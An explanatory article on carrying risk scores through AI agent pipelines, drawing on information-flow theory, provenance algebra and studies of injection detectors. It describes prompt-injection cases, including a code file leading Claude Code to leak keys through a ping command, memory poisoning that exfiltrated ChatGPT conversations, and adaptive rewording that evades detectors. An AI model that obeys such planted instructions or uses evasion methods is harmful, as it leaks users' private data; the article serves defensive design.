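# Attaching risk scores to data and actions in AI systems, and carrying them through model pipelines

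## What it means for risk to follow data

Risk propagation in AI systems means attaching a measure of risk to each piece of data a system takes in, and carrying that measure along as the system copies, summarises and acts on the data. The idea comes from computer security. In the 1970s, researchers in the United States, several of them under Air Force contract, worked out how a computer could enforce a file's classification, and what classification a new file should get when a program writes it from several old ones. Language models have revived the question and made it harder, because one model may read a payroll file, a stranger's web page and its user's instructions together, and then send an email.

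### Agents and two ways they fail

An agent is a language model that calls tools (search, email, files, code) in a loop to carry out a task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise them and save the summary to a text file. The agent searches the mailbox, retrieves messages and writes to the disk. The result of each call is added to the context, which is all the text the model receives when it chooses its next step.

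Data enters such a system at a source, such as a mailbox search or a file read. A sink is an action through which the system can leak data or do harm, such as sending a message, paying a bill, or running a command. Some tools are both. Fetching a web page, for example, brings in text but also sends out a web address, which can contain private data.

Two failures matter here: private data may reach a sink where it does not belong, and hostile content may influence what the agent does at a sink. Hostile content usually does this through prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in content the agent reads and meant to make it act against its user. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) distinguish direct injection, which an attacker types into the model's own prompt, from indirect injection, which is placed in an email, web page, file or tool result. They also point out that an attack does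 not need to contain instructions. If an invoice contains the attacker's bank account number, an agent that follows the user's plan exactly will still pay the attacker.

An agent cannot ignore every instruction it encounters during a task. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent summarising an issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and sensibly summarises both. Tool documentation is also outside text, and its purpose is to change what the agent does. They distinguish a useful adjustment from an attack by where the triggering text came from and how large a change it causes. The text's origin may not be apparent from its wording.

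### Leakage without an attacker

Leaks also happen when nobody is attacking. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, studied what they call data over-exposure. In their opening case a user asks an agent to take the date and amount of a payment from a transaction log and email them to an auditor. The file-reading tool returns the full record, and the agent forwards the credit card number and security code as well. Their definition is a piece of set arithmetic:

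D_OE = (D_trans \ (D_nec ∪ D_int)) ∩ D_total

Here D_total is everything the source returned and D_trans is what reached the sink. The formula removes from D_trans whatever the user meant to send (D_int) and whatever the sink needs to do its job (D_nec). The over-exposed data is the part of the remainder that came from the source.

Lin and colleagues collected 6,675 tools from an online marketplace to see what people use agents for, then built four agents with a total of 121 functions and ran them on GPT-5.1. They mapped 608 chains of tool calls that could carry data from a source to a sink, and wrote about five requests for each chain, each asking for only some of the available fields. The agents over-exposed data on 347 of the 608 chains (57%) and in 1,158 of the 3,035 requests (38%). In those 1,158 requests, 1,803 of the 2,756 fields that reached a sink (65%) should not have. Chains that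 leaked did so on about three of their five requests on average, so a single clean run is weak evidence that a chain is safe.

The study by Lin and colleagues is good evidence that agents over-share during ordinary work, but its rates are a poor guide to how often they do so in real offices. The records were synthetic, and the researchers wrote the requests specifically to push data from sources to sinks, which everyday requests often do not do. A committee of three language models decided which fields were necessary. Its decisions agreed closely with a manual check, but the check covered only requests in which the committee had already found a leak, so it could not show how many other requests had leaks that the committee missed.

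### Why a check on each action is not enough

Inspecting every action before it runs works when the danger is visible in the action itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack in which the danger was not visible. A malicious prompt in a code file instructed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret keys from a configuration file and then run `ping`, a routine command that tests whether a machine is reachable. The machine name in the command contained the keys, so looking it up sent them to the attacker. Claude Code asked for human approval before many commands that could send data out, but `ping` was on its list of harmless commands, and it was dangerous here only because of where its argument had come from.

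The problem gets worse when time passes between the arrival of the data and its effect. The same paper describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS in which a web page or document planted instructions in the app's long-term memory. The app then sent the user's later conversations to an outside server as part of the address of an invisible image. Girrens and Wang give a simpler example. On Monday a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice and keep the details, and on Tuesday the user tells it to pay the invoice from yesterday. The payment is what the user ordered. A check that covers only Tuesday finds a trusted user, a permitted tool and a well-formed account number, and misses the cause of the problem, which came in on Monday.

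*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) observed that most access controls govern immediate access to an object but ignore the paths that information can follow through a series of permitted accesses. *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (Biba, 1977) reached the same conclusion about sabotage. It argued that to stop indirect attacks, a system must know at each access "both the ultimate source and transfer path" of the information. Carrying a label with the data makes that knowledge available without searching the whole history each time.

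### Labels and their order

A label is a tag attached to data that records who may see it (confidentiality) or how far it can be trusted (integrity). Labels become useful once they have an order. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) began a series of reports that gave military classification a mathematical form. In the resulting model, a program may read only files at or below its own level and write only to files at or above it. The rule on writing stops a program that can read secret files from writing to an unclassified one, even if it would not have copied anything secret.

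That makes the military model suitable for a component nobody can vouch for. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers should treat the language model as an operating system treats an unknown process, and enforce limits from outside it. The military model also had exceptions from early on. Bell (1974), in a later volume of *Secure Computer Systems*, exempted subjects from the writing rule if someone had demonstrated that they would not abuse the exemption.

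Denning generalised the scheme. Her model has a set of security classes, a relation A → B meaning that information in class A may flow into class B, and an operator ⊕ that gives the class of a result from the classes of its inputs. If a program computes a value from a₁ to aₙ and puts it in b, the flow is secure only when

class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b).

The operator ⊕ is a propagation rule that determines the label an output inherits. When the labels are unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret, ⊕ picks the higher one. In other schemes, some labels do not outrank each other. Denning imagines a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records. Medical data may flow only to places marked for medical data, financial data only to places marked for financial data, and a mixture only to places with both marks. Denning shows that under mild assumptions any such scheme forms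 a lattice, an order in which every pair of labels has a least label above both.

In her model, if data may flow from class A to class B and from B to C, it may also flow from A to C, so a sequence of steps is secure whenever each step is. For agents, this means that checking one action at a time is enough, provided that the labels have travelled with the data. A drawback is that the operator ⊕ computes an output's class only from the classes of the inputs, regardless of what the program did with them. The output of a program that prints a salary list gets the same class as the output of one that reports only whether the list is empty.

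Integrity runs the other way. Secret data must not flow down to a public place, and untrusted data must not flow up into a trusted decision. Biba's example of why one label cannot do both jobs is a database of interstate transport routes, which many users may read but which very few should be able to alter, since logistics programs rely on it in an emergency. One of his proposals, the low-water mark, lowers a program's integrity to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read:

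new level = min(program's level, object's level).

Biba himself found that this worked badly. A program's integrity level can only fall, so a program may read one low-integrity file and lose the right to modify the files it needs until it is restarted. An agent that opens a web page halfway through a task has much the same problem.

### From a label to a number

A risk weight is a number attached to data or to an action, in place of a label or alongside one. A sensitivity weight represents how much harm disclosing the data would do. A distrust weight is the estimated probability that the data contains hostile content. Expressing integrity as distrust is slightly more convenient because a higher number is then worse on both scales.

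Numeric weights let a system allow a mild case, ask the user about a moderate one and refuse a severe one. A strict rule based on labels must treat everything under the same label alike, even though "confidential" may cover both the canteen rota and the payroll. Distrust can also be tested, because it is a probability. If an operator gives a thousand web pages a distrust of 0.05, about fifty of them should turn out to be hostile, and a count of two or three hundred would show that the estimates are wrong. Weights can also accumulate over a long task, and a system can reduce them when it has reason to think that little of an input reached the output.

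A single numeric scale cannot express Denning's branching orders. A medical file and a bank statement might both score 0.6, yet the hospital should see only the medical file. A number therefore works better alongside a label than in place of one. Denning's result about sequences of steps also does not automatically apply to scores, because it depends on every output inheriting at least the restrictions of its inputs. If a system lowers a weight because it estimates that little information flowed, it loses that guarantee, and its safety depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

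### Measuring flow in bits

For Denning, information flows whenever one value affects another, however slightly. In her example, b is not zero, and a program runs the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0". Anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the program never changed b. Her model forbids this flow when a is secret and b is public, just as it forbids copying a into b.

Information theory measures the flow in bits. An output that can take n different values carries at most log₂ n bits about whatever determined it, so a yes/no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among eight carries at most three. An output can reach its maximum only when all its values are equally likely. If *a* is equally likely to have any of 256 values, including zero, learning its exact value gives eight bits. The answer to "is it zero?" gives about 0.04 bits on average because it is nearly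 always no, but a yes gives all eight.

Small flows of information add up, and ten yes/no answers can single out one person among 1,024. The limit on free text is too high to be of much use, because a reply of 100 tokens (the word-pieces in which models write), drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, could in principle carry more than 1,600 bits. Bits can also measure how much an outsider can steer an action. If a web page can influence only which of eight approved suppliers receives an order, its author has at most three bits of control over that order.

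Bits measure how much information is passed on, not how much harm it can do. A single bit can disclose whether an employee is about to lose her job or determine whether a payment goes out. To judge an action, a system needs both the data's risk score and a rough estimate of how much of the data reached the action.

### An assistant with a salary spreadsheet

Suppose a company wants a quote for payroll software from a vendor with eight price tiers based on number of staff. An employee asks an assistant to find the right tier and write to the vendor. The assistant reads the request, opens the salary spreadsheet to count the staff, reads the vendor's web page, and proposes an email to an outside address. The weights below are illustrative and were not measured.

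| Input | Sensitivity | Distrust | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| User request | 0.1 | 0 | Disclosure would do little harm; the system takes the user's word as genuine |
| Salary spreadsheet | 0.8 | 0.01 | Disclosure would do serious harm; a 1% chance that someone has planted hostile content in it |
| Vendor's web page | 0 | 0.05 | Already public; a 5% chance of hostile content |

Sensitivity runs from 0, for public data, to 1, for the worst disclosure the company plans for. A score of 0.8 is a position on this scale of harm, not a probability. Like Girrens and Wang, we assume that the request has zero distrust, which would be wrong if the employee had pasted in text from elsewhere.

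The proposed email might name only the tier, which gives the vendor at most three bits about the spreadsheet. It might attach the whole sheet because the assistant did not trim it, as happened with the auditor and the credit card. Or it might include a full staff list because the assistant followed a hidden instruction on the web page to send one "for an accurate quote". All three emails go to the same address through the same tool. A scan of the text would probably catch an attached salary table, but it would be less likely to catch figures that the model had reworded or encoded.

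The model had all three inputs in one context when it wrote the draft, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists separating such mixed flows inside a model as an unsolved research problem. Strict labelling therefore treats every version of the email as salary data that a hostile page may have influenced, even the version that contains only a tier. Applying this rule to everything an assistant writes leads to label creep, where restrictive labels spread until they block useful work.

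## Giving data its first weight

The weights in the salary example were illustrative. A working system has to assign real weights as data enters, before the model reads everything together. It can base them on the data's source, existing permissions, labels written by a language model, or the output of a detector that reads the text. Each method fails in a different way, and most systems will need more than one.

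### Where the data came from

Origin is the easiest evidence to get. The system can identify which tool returned a piece of text, and often which sender or site it came from. An operator assigns each origin a weight, and everything from that origin starts with that weight. An attacker cannot change the weight by wording the text differently, which is an advantage over any method that relies on the text's content.

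The weakness of weighting data by origin is that everything from one origin gets the same weight, even though a respectable news site also carries readers' comments and a thief can use a colleague's account. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, collected injections that a deployed browser agent encountered on live websites over about a year. Their twelve types of site include news articles, forums and shared documents. Proof of origin does not solve this problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says signed documentation might justify a lighter restriction, but warns that a signature shows where something came from, not whether it is safe.

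An operator can assign a distrust weight to a data source by counting how many of its past messages were hostile. If staff check 200 messages from a supplier and find nothing hostile, the weight should still be above zero. A common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at three divided by the number checked, or 1.5% here. A new sender has no record, so the operator has to use the rate for similar senders.

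### Permissions and markings that already exist

Most organisations have already decided who may open and edit their files, and they sometimes mark a file "confidential". A system can use these settings to assign a first weight without reading the content. The list of readers is a clue to sensitivity, since a spreadsheet that only four payroll staff can open probably deserves a higher weight than one open to the whole company. The system can also use the list of editors to judge how far to trust the content. A document that anyone with the link can edit deserves some distrust, even if it sits on the company's own server.

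These settings are reliable only if people maintain them. If somebody opens the payroll folder to all staff for one meeting and forgets to close it, the system will treat the payroll as harmless. A marking usually covers a whole file even if only one column is sensitive, and it may disappear when somebody exports the data. Permissions also record who may read a file, not how much harm disclosure would do, and a canteen rota may be restricted simply because nobody else needs it. It seems safer to let a narrow list of readers raise a sensitivity weight than to let a wide one lower it.

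### Labels written by a language model

A language model can draft labels where none exist. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a defence that uses such labels. SEAgent labels tools, agents and document databases, not individual pieces of data. To label a tool, the model receives a description of the tool's function, inputs and outputs, and fills in five fields.

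| Field | Possible values | What it describes | Agreement with human labels (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Local, external, physical | What the tool acts on | 1.00 |
| Action | Read, write, execute | The type of operation | 0.89 |
| Sensitivity | Low, moderate, high | Harm the operation could do | 0.77 |
| Privacy | General, personal | Whether the result may hold personal data | 0.87 |
| Integrity | Trusted, unfiltered | Whether the result may hold hostile content | 0.92 |

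"Sensitivity" here grades the operation. The field closest to a sensitivity weight on data is privacy. Integrity is a distrust weight with only two values.

To test the method, Ji and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model and human annotators the same descriptions of 80 tools from InjecAgent, a set of test attacks. The last column of the table gives Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa over all five fields together was 0.95, higher than the average of the five separate kappas (0.89), probably because pooling fields with different sets of values makes chance agreement rarer. A high kappa doesn't show that the labels were accurate, since the annotators could have been wrong too.

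Sensitivity is the weakest field and matters most, because all four of SEAgent's rules in the tests depended on it. The annotators graded a tool that opens web addresses as moderate because it could help a phishing attack, but o1 graded it as low. One of the rules stops unfiltered outside content from triggering a write or execute action of moderate or high sensitivity, so a grade that is one step too low can prevent the rule from applying. Ji and colleagues therefore have people correct the model's labels. With the corrected labels, SEAgent stopped every attack in two test sets, but this result does not measure how well uncorrected labels would work.

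In a test on ordinary tasks, SEAgent wrongly stopped two, which shows a drawback of giving a whole tool one label. In both tasks, the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled "unfiltered", and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would have let both tasks through, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so it would also allow the attacks that the label was meant to block.

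SEAgent also assumes that the tools come from a trusted supplier. Without that assumption, a malicious tool's author would write the description that the model uses to work out the tool's label.

### Detectors that read the content

A personal-data detector finds stretches of text that look like names, addresses or card numbers and labels each with a type. Detectors use fixed patterns for rigid formats and trained models for names and other free text. Both methods produce false matches. The standard checksum for card numbers, for instance, accepts one in ten random strings of digits. The detector does not supply the weight, so somebody still has to decide how much worse a leaked card number is than a leaked first name.

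Such detectors miss data that is sensitive only in context. In the salary spreadsheet, a detector may find the names but miss the pay column because it contains only numbers. Chen and colleagues needed to remove personal data from real web pages before using them in a benchmark. After running a masking model, they used one language model to replace the remaining identifiers and another to check the result. People also inspected about a tenth of the pages. These extra steps suggest that they thought masking alone was not enough.

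An injection detector usually gives a page or message a score between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold, and any score above it counts as an alarm. Chen and colleagues tested sixteen models as detectors on 18,350 pages, half of them with an injection. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, had the highest F1 score of the sixteen, a measure that balances missed attacks against false alarms, but it wrongly flagged 14 to 15% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, wrongly flagged only 4 to 5% but missed about a fifth of the injections. BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector they trained on similar pages, beat them all. It wrongly flagged 1.4% of clean pages in HTML, and 7.4% when the same pages were in Markdown, a simpler text format.

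A model that can detect an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues also had fifteen of the models carry out tasks on the hostile pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page when asked to classify it. A detector's result is therefore of little use unless the system attaches it to the data and enforces it outside the model.

### What an alarm is worth

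Suppose a detector catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 2% of clean pages, and one page in a thousand is hostile. Out of 100,000 pages, 100 are hostile and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 clean pages. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.045,

or about 4.5%. The alarm is still informative, since it raises the chance from 0.1%, but a system that set the distrust weight to 0.95 after an alarm would be wrong by a factor of about twenty. A page that raises no alarm has about one chance in 20,000 of being hostile.

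The same calculation works for the measured detectors. The catch rates below are calculated from the accuracy and false-alarm rates that Chen and colleagues report for HTML pages. The last column again assumes that one page in a thousand is hostile.

| Detector | Injections caught | Clean pages flagged | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 95% | 2% | 4.5% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% | 7% |
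| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14% | 0.7% |

Astra ranks above Opus on F1 because half of the test pages were hostile. When hostile pages are rare, most alarms are false, and an alarm from Opus is about three times as likely to be correct as one from Astra.

The pages collected for the benchmark show a similar effect in real traffic. A classifier in the deployed agent had flagged about 603,000 pages, and the researchers added others that contained suspicious phrases. After they removed duplicates, a panel of three language models confirmed an injection in only 5.3% of the remaining pages. The added pages make the classifier's own hit rate uncertain, but even if it had flagged every confirmed page, about nine in ten of its flags would have failed the check.

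Origin and detector work well together because the origin supplies a starting rate, which the detector then adjusts. The vendor's page in the salary example began with a distrust weight of 0.05 because one in twenty such pages is hostile. An alarm from the 95% detector would raise that weight to about 0.71. The same alarm on an average page would give a weight of only 0.045.

### Why a score is not yet a probability

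Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A detector's score may not be calibrated, even if it is labeled a probability in the software. Training raises scores on example attacks and lowers them on clean examples, so the scores depend partly on how many of each the trainers happened to collect.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three released detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that 1% of the clean prompts in a standard collection would raise an alarm, then applied the same threshold to other material. On clean emails and tables, the false-alarm rate rose to 14.5% for the larger Prompt Guard and to 40% for ProtectAI-v2. The larger Prompt Guard also missed 104 of 150 documents with an added instruction to change the form of the model's answer, such as to reply in another language.

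The threshold for that detector was 0.004, so every attack it missed had a score that implied less than a 0.4% chance of attack. Yet of the roughly 770 documents that scored below the threshold, 104 (13.5%) were attacks. If only one document in a thousand had been hostile, about 0.08% of the documents below the threshold would have been attacks, and the low scores would have looked reasonable. But a low score would then have added almost no information, because it would have lowered the chance of attack only from 0.1% to about 0.08%.

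The usual measure of calibration can hide this. It sorts documents into bins by score and averages the gap between what the scores claim and what turned out to be true:

error = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in bin b − share of attacks in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of documents in bin b and N is the total. If attacks are rare, clean documents dominate the sum. In another of Biswas's tests, the larger Prompt Guard had an error of only 0.06 over all documents, while the attacks among them had an average score of about 0.09.

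Biswas treats the gap between that 0.09 and a perfect 1 as a calibration error on attacks, which is open to dispute. About 7% of the documents in that test were attacks. A detector that gave every document a score of 0.07 would be perfectly calibrated by the usual measure but useless for telling documents apart. An operator has to check both that the scores separate hostile from clean documents and that each score matches the actual rate of attacks among the documents that receive it.

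Only the second problem is easy to fix. An operator can collect checked examples from the system's own traffic, group them by score, and replace each score with the share of its group that was hostile. This works if hostile documents tend to score higher than clean ones. Biswas also used a general language model as a detector, and it ranked a random attack above a random clean document 91% of the time. It missed four in five attacks only because its threshold was too high. On the same documents, ProtectAI-v2 ranked the attack higher just 42% of the time, which is worse than chance, so a new threshold would not help.

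This study used small detectors and very short test documents, and its attacks inside documents all came from one collection, so its miss rates are not a reliable estimate for a detector like BrowseSafe-Guard. But the way its thresholds failed on new material is a concern for other detectors too.

### Drift and attackers who adapt

Even a calibrated weight is valid only for traffic like the traffic it was measured on. Sites change their layout, the share of hostile pages rises or falls, and attackers learn what a detector reacts to. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a study of several detection techniques, reports a small preliminary test in which one detector caught 19 of 20 attacks at first and none of 20 once the attacker took account of how it scored text. Biswas found that automatic rewording got most injections past two released detectors, although the reworded versions worked less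 often on the target model.

Retraining on the new attacks helps, but it can greatly increase false alarms. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), researchers retrained a detector on their own hostile pop-ups. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from about 90% to zero on both agents tested, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 39% on one agent and 77% on the other. The detector seems largely to have learned to flag pop-ups in general, and the test does not show how well it would work against an attacker who adapted again.

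This affects how much a detector's silence should lower the distrust weight. For the vendor's page, silence from the 95% detector would lower it from 0.05 to about 0.003. But if the page's author had tuned the text to evade that detector, silence would not be evidence of safety, and the weight should stay at 0.05. For sources that an attacker can write to, a cautious system would raise the weight after an alarm but would not lower it below the level set by origin when the detector is silent.

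Drift is also hard to notice. With only one hostile page in every 20,000 that pass, a check of a thousand passed pages will usually find none, even if the detector has become somewhat worse. Operators can learn more by planting known injections and counting how many the detector catches. False alarms are easier to measure but also need a large sample. In the pop-up study, none of the detectors raised an alarm in 60 runs on ordinary pages. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of pages would pass the same test about 30% of the time.

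### Grades and quantities

SEAgent's low, moderate and high are ordered grades, which show that high is worse than moderate but not by how much. A system can safely take the highest grade in a group or block everything above a given grade. But adding, averaging or dividing requires true quantities, where 0.8 is twice as bad as 0.4.

*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, proposes a rule that divides the trust in an agent's information and plan by the risk of the action, and allows the action if the result is high enough. When risk is graded in words, the numbers chosen for the grades can change which of two actions looks safer. Suppose one action has a trust of 0.9 and high risk, and another has a trust of 0.4 and moderate risk. If moderate counts as 2 and high as 3, the ratios are 0.3 and 0.2, and the first action looks safer. If they count as 10 and 100, the ratios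 are 0.009 and 0.04, and the second looks safer.

An operator can measure distrust as a true quantity by counting hostile pages. Sensitivity is harder to measure, because few organisations have had enough leaks to calculate the average harm. An operator can instead estimate the financial cost of leaking a few reference files and score other files by comparison. Otherwise, it is more honest to keep sensitivity as grades and use only the operations that grades support.

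### How much text should share one weight

A weight can cover a whole document, a field, a passage or a single token. One weight for the whole document is simple to maintain, but it gives the staff count in the salary spreadsheet the same weight as the salaries. Weights on fields suit structured data. In the auditor's case from the first section, they would have separated the date and amount from the card's security code. Tokens are usually too small, since a single digit of a salary is not sensitive. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests using boundaries that already exist, such as separate messages, the role of whoever supplied the text, or the web origin of each part of a page.

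The choice of unit also changes what a detector finds. ProtectAI-v2 gave harmless-sounding injected instructions an average score of 0.52 when Biswas presented them alone, and 0.07 when they were inside an ordinary document. This favors scanning passages separately. But if a detector wrongly flags 2% of passages and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one passage on 64% of clean fifty-passage pages. An operator who changes the unit therefore has to recalibrate. Small units also lose meaning that depends on the combination, such as when one field holds a name and the next holds a diagnosis.

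### Data without a label

Some data will arrive that no rule covers. A default weight of zero lets risky data enter unflagged through any gap in the labelling, while a maximum default means that every gap adds to label creep.

The wording of a rule can also set the default implicitly. One of SEAgent's rules blocks an action if the database's integrity equals "unfiltered" and the tool's sensitivity is not "low". On a literal reading, a tool with no sensitivity grade meets the second condition, but a database with no integrity label does not meet the first. SEAgent allows any action that no rule blocks, so forgetting to label the database would let the action through.

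A reasonable default for an unknown web page is the measured rate for pages of its kind. An unmarked internal file could take the weight of the most sensitive file in its folder until somebody looks at it. In both cases, the system should record that the number is a default. If one more page turns out to be hostile, a distrust of 0.05 based on a thousand checked pages should barely change, while a guessed 0.05 should change much more.

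## Combining weights when pieces of data meet

In the salary example, the assistant reads a request, a spreadsheet and a vendor's web page, then writes one email. The inputs have distrust weights of 0, 0.01 and 0.05. The table shows the email's weight under three common propagation rules, assuming every input affected the email.

| Rule | Formula | Distrust of the email |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | max(w₁, …, wₙ) | 0.05 |
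| Probability that at least one input is hostile | 1 − (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂)…(1 − wₙ) | 0.0595 |
| Capped sum | min(w₁ + … + wₙ, cap) | 0.06 |

The results barely differ because there are few inputs and their weights are small. If an agent reads twenty web pages with a distrust of 0.05 each, the maximum is still 0.05, but the probability rule gives 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64, and the sum reaches 1. An operator who blocks actions above 0.5 would allow the action under the maximum rule and block it under the other two.

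### Inputs that share a cause

The probability rule assumes that the inputs are independent, meaning that finding one hostile page does not change the chance that the next one is hostile. Twenty copies of one press release break this assumption because either all of them are hostile or none is, so their combined distrust should still be 0.05.

Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Suppose all twenty pages come from one site. There is a 4% chance that an attacker controls the whole site, and a separate 1% chance for each page that somebody has tampered with that page alone. Each page still has a distrust of about 0.05, but for the twenty together it is

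1 − 0.96 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.21.

The same twenty weights can therefore give 0.05, 0.21 or 0.64, and nothing in the weights themselves shows which is right. They do set limits, however. Whatever the dependence between the inputs,

max(wᵢ) ≤ P(at least one is hostile) ≤ min(1, Σ wᵢ).

Combined distrust reaches its upper limit when no two inputs are ever hostile at once, and its lower limit when the other inputs are hostile only if the most suspect one is. Taking the highest value gives the lower limit, so it is the most lenient choice possible for distrust, even though it is the strict choice for labels.

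A workable compromise is to group inputs that probably share a cause, take the maximum within each group, and apply the probability rule across groups. Twenty pages from four sites would then get 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 0.19. That score is too low for sites where outsiders can edit individual pages, as the example with 0.21 shows, so an operator should count those pages separately.

### Allowing for influence

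The rules so far treat every input as if it had fully affected the output. A less strict version multiplies each weight by an influence score aᵢ between 0 and 1:

1 − (1 − a₁w₁)(1 − a₂w₂)…(1 − aₙwₙ).

The result is a probability only if aᵢ is the chance that hostile content in input i, if there is any, would change the output. If this chance is 0.2 for the vendor's page and 1 for the spreadsheet, the distrust of the email falls from 0.0595 to about 0.02. Values of aᵢ measured on ordinary pages would probably be too low, because attackers write injections to have more influence than the text around them.

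A weighted average, Σaᵢwᵢ / Σaᵢ, is unsafe, even though it looks similar. If an agent reads one page with a distrust of 0.9 and twenty harmless pages, all with equal influence, the average is about 0.04. The suspect page is still just as dangerous, and anyone could lower the average further by adding more harmless text. Under the rules in the table, an extra input can never lower the result.

### Why harm needs a different rule

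The probability rule doesn't work for sensitivity, because sensitivity is not a probability. Suppose an email quotes twenty canteen rotas, each with a sensitivity of 0.1. The rule gives the email a sensitivity of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88, which is higher than the salary spreadsheet's 0.8.

The maximum is a better choice for grades and rough scales. An email that draws on the rotas and the salaries gets 0.8, the same as the salaries alone. But the maximum ignores quantity, so one payroll scores the same as fifty. If the operator has estimated sensitivity in money, a sum is more accurate, as long as the losses do not overlap. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) uses both, taking the maximum for the sensitivity of data and a sum for an agent's capabilities.

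With a plain sum, many minor items can outweigh one serious item. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, call this the dominance problem and deal with it by a cap. Their scheme scores agents in financial institutions partly by the tools they can use:

T = min(Σ wₛnₛ, T_max),

where nₛ is the number of tools in severity class s and wₛ is the weight of that class. The cap stops a long list of read-only tools from making an agent look more dangerous than one that can place trades. It also means that two agents above the cap get the same score, however different their tools are.

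Influence scores are also harder to apply to harm. If half of the spreadsheet reached the email, multiplying 0.8 by 0.5 gives 0.4, but leaking half of the salaries may do nearly as much damage as leaking all of them.

### Joint and alternative use

Database researchers have a general theory of rules like these. A database query builds new rows out of old ones, and each new row may need to carry a probability, a security level or a record of its origins. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen showed in *Provenance Semirings* (2007) that several ways of calculating these labels are special cases of one algebra with two operations. As *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (2022) explains, multiplication represents joint use of data, when a result needs all of it, and addition represents alternative use, when either piece of data would be enough.

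The two operations need not be ordinary addition and multiplication. A commutative semiring is a set of values with two operations, written + and ·, for which order and grouping make no difference. Its values include a 0 and a 1, with a + 0 = a, a·1 = a and a·0 = 0. Multiplication distributes over addition, so a·(b + c) = a·b + a·c. The slides *Provenance for database transformations* justify such laws on the grounds that equivalent queries should produce the same annotations. For an agent, merging twenty pages in four batches should therefore give the same weight as merging them all at once.

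*Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking* (2017) lists several examples, including these four:

| Values | Joint use (a·b) | Alternative use (a + b) |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance levels, from public to top secret | Higher level | Lower level |
| Confidence scores from 0 to 1 | Product | Higher score |
| "Fuzzy" scores from 0 to 1 | Lower score | Higher score |
| Costs | Sum | Lower cost |

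The joint operations match the rules at the start of this section. If confidence is 1 minus distrust, the spreadsheet and the web page have confidences of 0.99 and 0.95. Multiplying them gives 0.9405, a distrust of 0.0595, which matches the probability rule. Taking the lower one gives 0.95, a distrust of 0.05, which matches the maximum rule. Adding the distrust weights as costs gives 0.06, which matches the sum rule. Denning's operator for combining security classes is also a joint operation, although she wrote it as ⊕.

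The alternative operation is new. Suppose the company's published annual report also states the number of staff. The vendor's price tier then follows either from the secret spreadsheet and the public price list, or from the public report and the same price list. With clearance levels the result is

min(max(secret, public), max(public, public)) = public.

*Locality Theorems in Semiring Semantics* (2023) describes such a value as the clearance a person needs to establish that a statement is true. Anyone could work out the tier from public documents, so naming it reveals no secret.

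This reasoning covers only the tier, not the rest of the email. A query specifies which rows it uses and how, but a language model that has read both documents might add anything from the secret one. The same applies to trust. If ordinary code finds the same bank account number in the company's own records and on a web page, the number can have the confidence of the more trusted source. But if a model read both and chose one, a hostile page may have influenced the choice. A cautious system therefore treats everything in the model's context as joint use, and uses the alternative operation only for values it has checked without the model.

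### Counting the same source twice

With variables in place of numbers, the algebra produces a polynomial that records how a result came about. Gatterbauer's *Principles of scalable data management* gives the example 2r² + rs, which describes a row with three derivations, two that use r twice and one that uses r and s once each. A system can store the polynomial and later calculate whichever score it needs.

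The term r² also shows how double counting happens. If r has a confidence of 0.9, the product rule gives 0.81 for a result that uses r twice. But r is either clean or hostile, and using it twice does not make it more likely to be hostile, so the confidence should stay at 0.9. The maximum rule for distrust avoids this error because max(a, a) = a.

Agents are especially prone to double counting because they reread their own work. Suppose an agent reads a page with a distrust score of 0.05 and writes a note. At each later step, it rereads the page and all its earlier notes, then writes another. If the system applies the probability rule each time, the notes get scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.19 and so on, and the sixth gets 1 − 0.95³², or about 0.81. All six notes depend on the same page, so that page should not raise any of their scores above 0.05.

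The solution is to carry the origins along with the number. *Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2026) describes two semirings that do this. For 2r² + rs, the lineage semiring keeps one set of all contributing origins, {r, s}, while the why semiring keeps each sufficient combination separately, as {r} and {r, s}. In both, a repeated origin appears only once in a set. A system that stores lineage can apply the probability rule to the origins, so both the sixth note and twenty copies of the page get 0.05.

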